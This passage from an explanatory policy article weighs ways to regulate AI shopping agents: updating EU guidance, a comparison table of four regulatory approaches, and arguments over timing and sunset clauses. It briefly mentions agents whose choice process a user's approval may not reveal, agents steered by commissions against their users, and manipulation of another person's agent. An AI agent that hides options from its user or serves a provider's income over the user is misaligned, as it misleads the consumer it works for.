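Busch wants the Commission to start before the act arrives, first by updating its guidance on the existing directives, since much of their wording is technology-neutral. Once it is clear which commerce protocols will last, legislators could turn the rules about buttons into rules for protocols. He also suggests regulating agents according to how much they do alone, with lighter rules where a person confirms each purchase and compulsory confirmation above a certain price. But Maya's approval is a weak reason to relax the rules on how the agent made its choice, since A may not appear in the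 request she approves.

### Cost, speed and what each approach leaves out

| Approach | Speed | Main costs | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcing existing law | Weeks for a negotiated change, often years for a disputed case | Regulators' staff and audits; legal uncertainty for companies | Disclosed commissions, blocked agents, rules that depend on a screen |
| Updating official guidance | Months | Low | Anything the existing wording can't support, since guidance can't create duties |
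| AI AGENT Act | Unlikely before 2028, allowing for a new bill and FTC rules | Interfaces for platforms, registration for providers, less advertising income for free agents | Smaller shops, honest errors, users outside the US |
| Digital Fairness Act | About September 2029 at the pace of the Digital Services Act | New compliance work, including for small traders | Contract validity and the order button, unless legislators deal with them elsewhere |

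Busch thinks acting too late is now a greater danger than acting too early, because the EU regulated online platforms only after a few had become dominant. He also expects uncertainty to keep cautious providers out of Europe while bolder ones launch anyway. The concentration figures for agent orders support him, but they also show how fast the market changes. A law written in August 2026 around the leading shopping agents would have left out Muse.

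Since the approaches work at different speeds, regulators and legislators can use more than one. Regulators can act against false claims, hidden commissions and unfair terms today, and guidance could settle most of the doubts about rankings and vague boasts within a year. Legislation is worth the effort and delay where existing law can't be interpreted to cover the problem. The clearest cases are a ban on manipulating another person's agent, a rule on whether an agent can acknowledge a payment, and a limit on commissions that applies even when they are disclosed. Access to platforms also needs legislation if voters want it, because neither consumer law nor the Ninth Circuit's ruling obliges a shop to admit anyone's agent.

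Bartholomew and Becher want any such law to expire after a set period unless legislators renew it. That suits technical rules, such as which protocol an interface must support, because the right answer may change in three years. It suits a duty of loyalty less well, because providers will still be tempted to profit from their users' choices after the software changes. A company that expected the duty to lapse could also plan its business around waiting for it to end.
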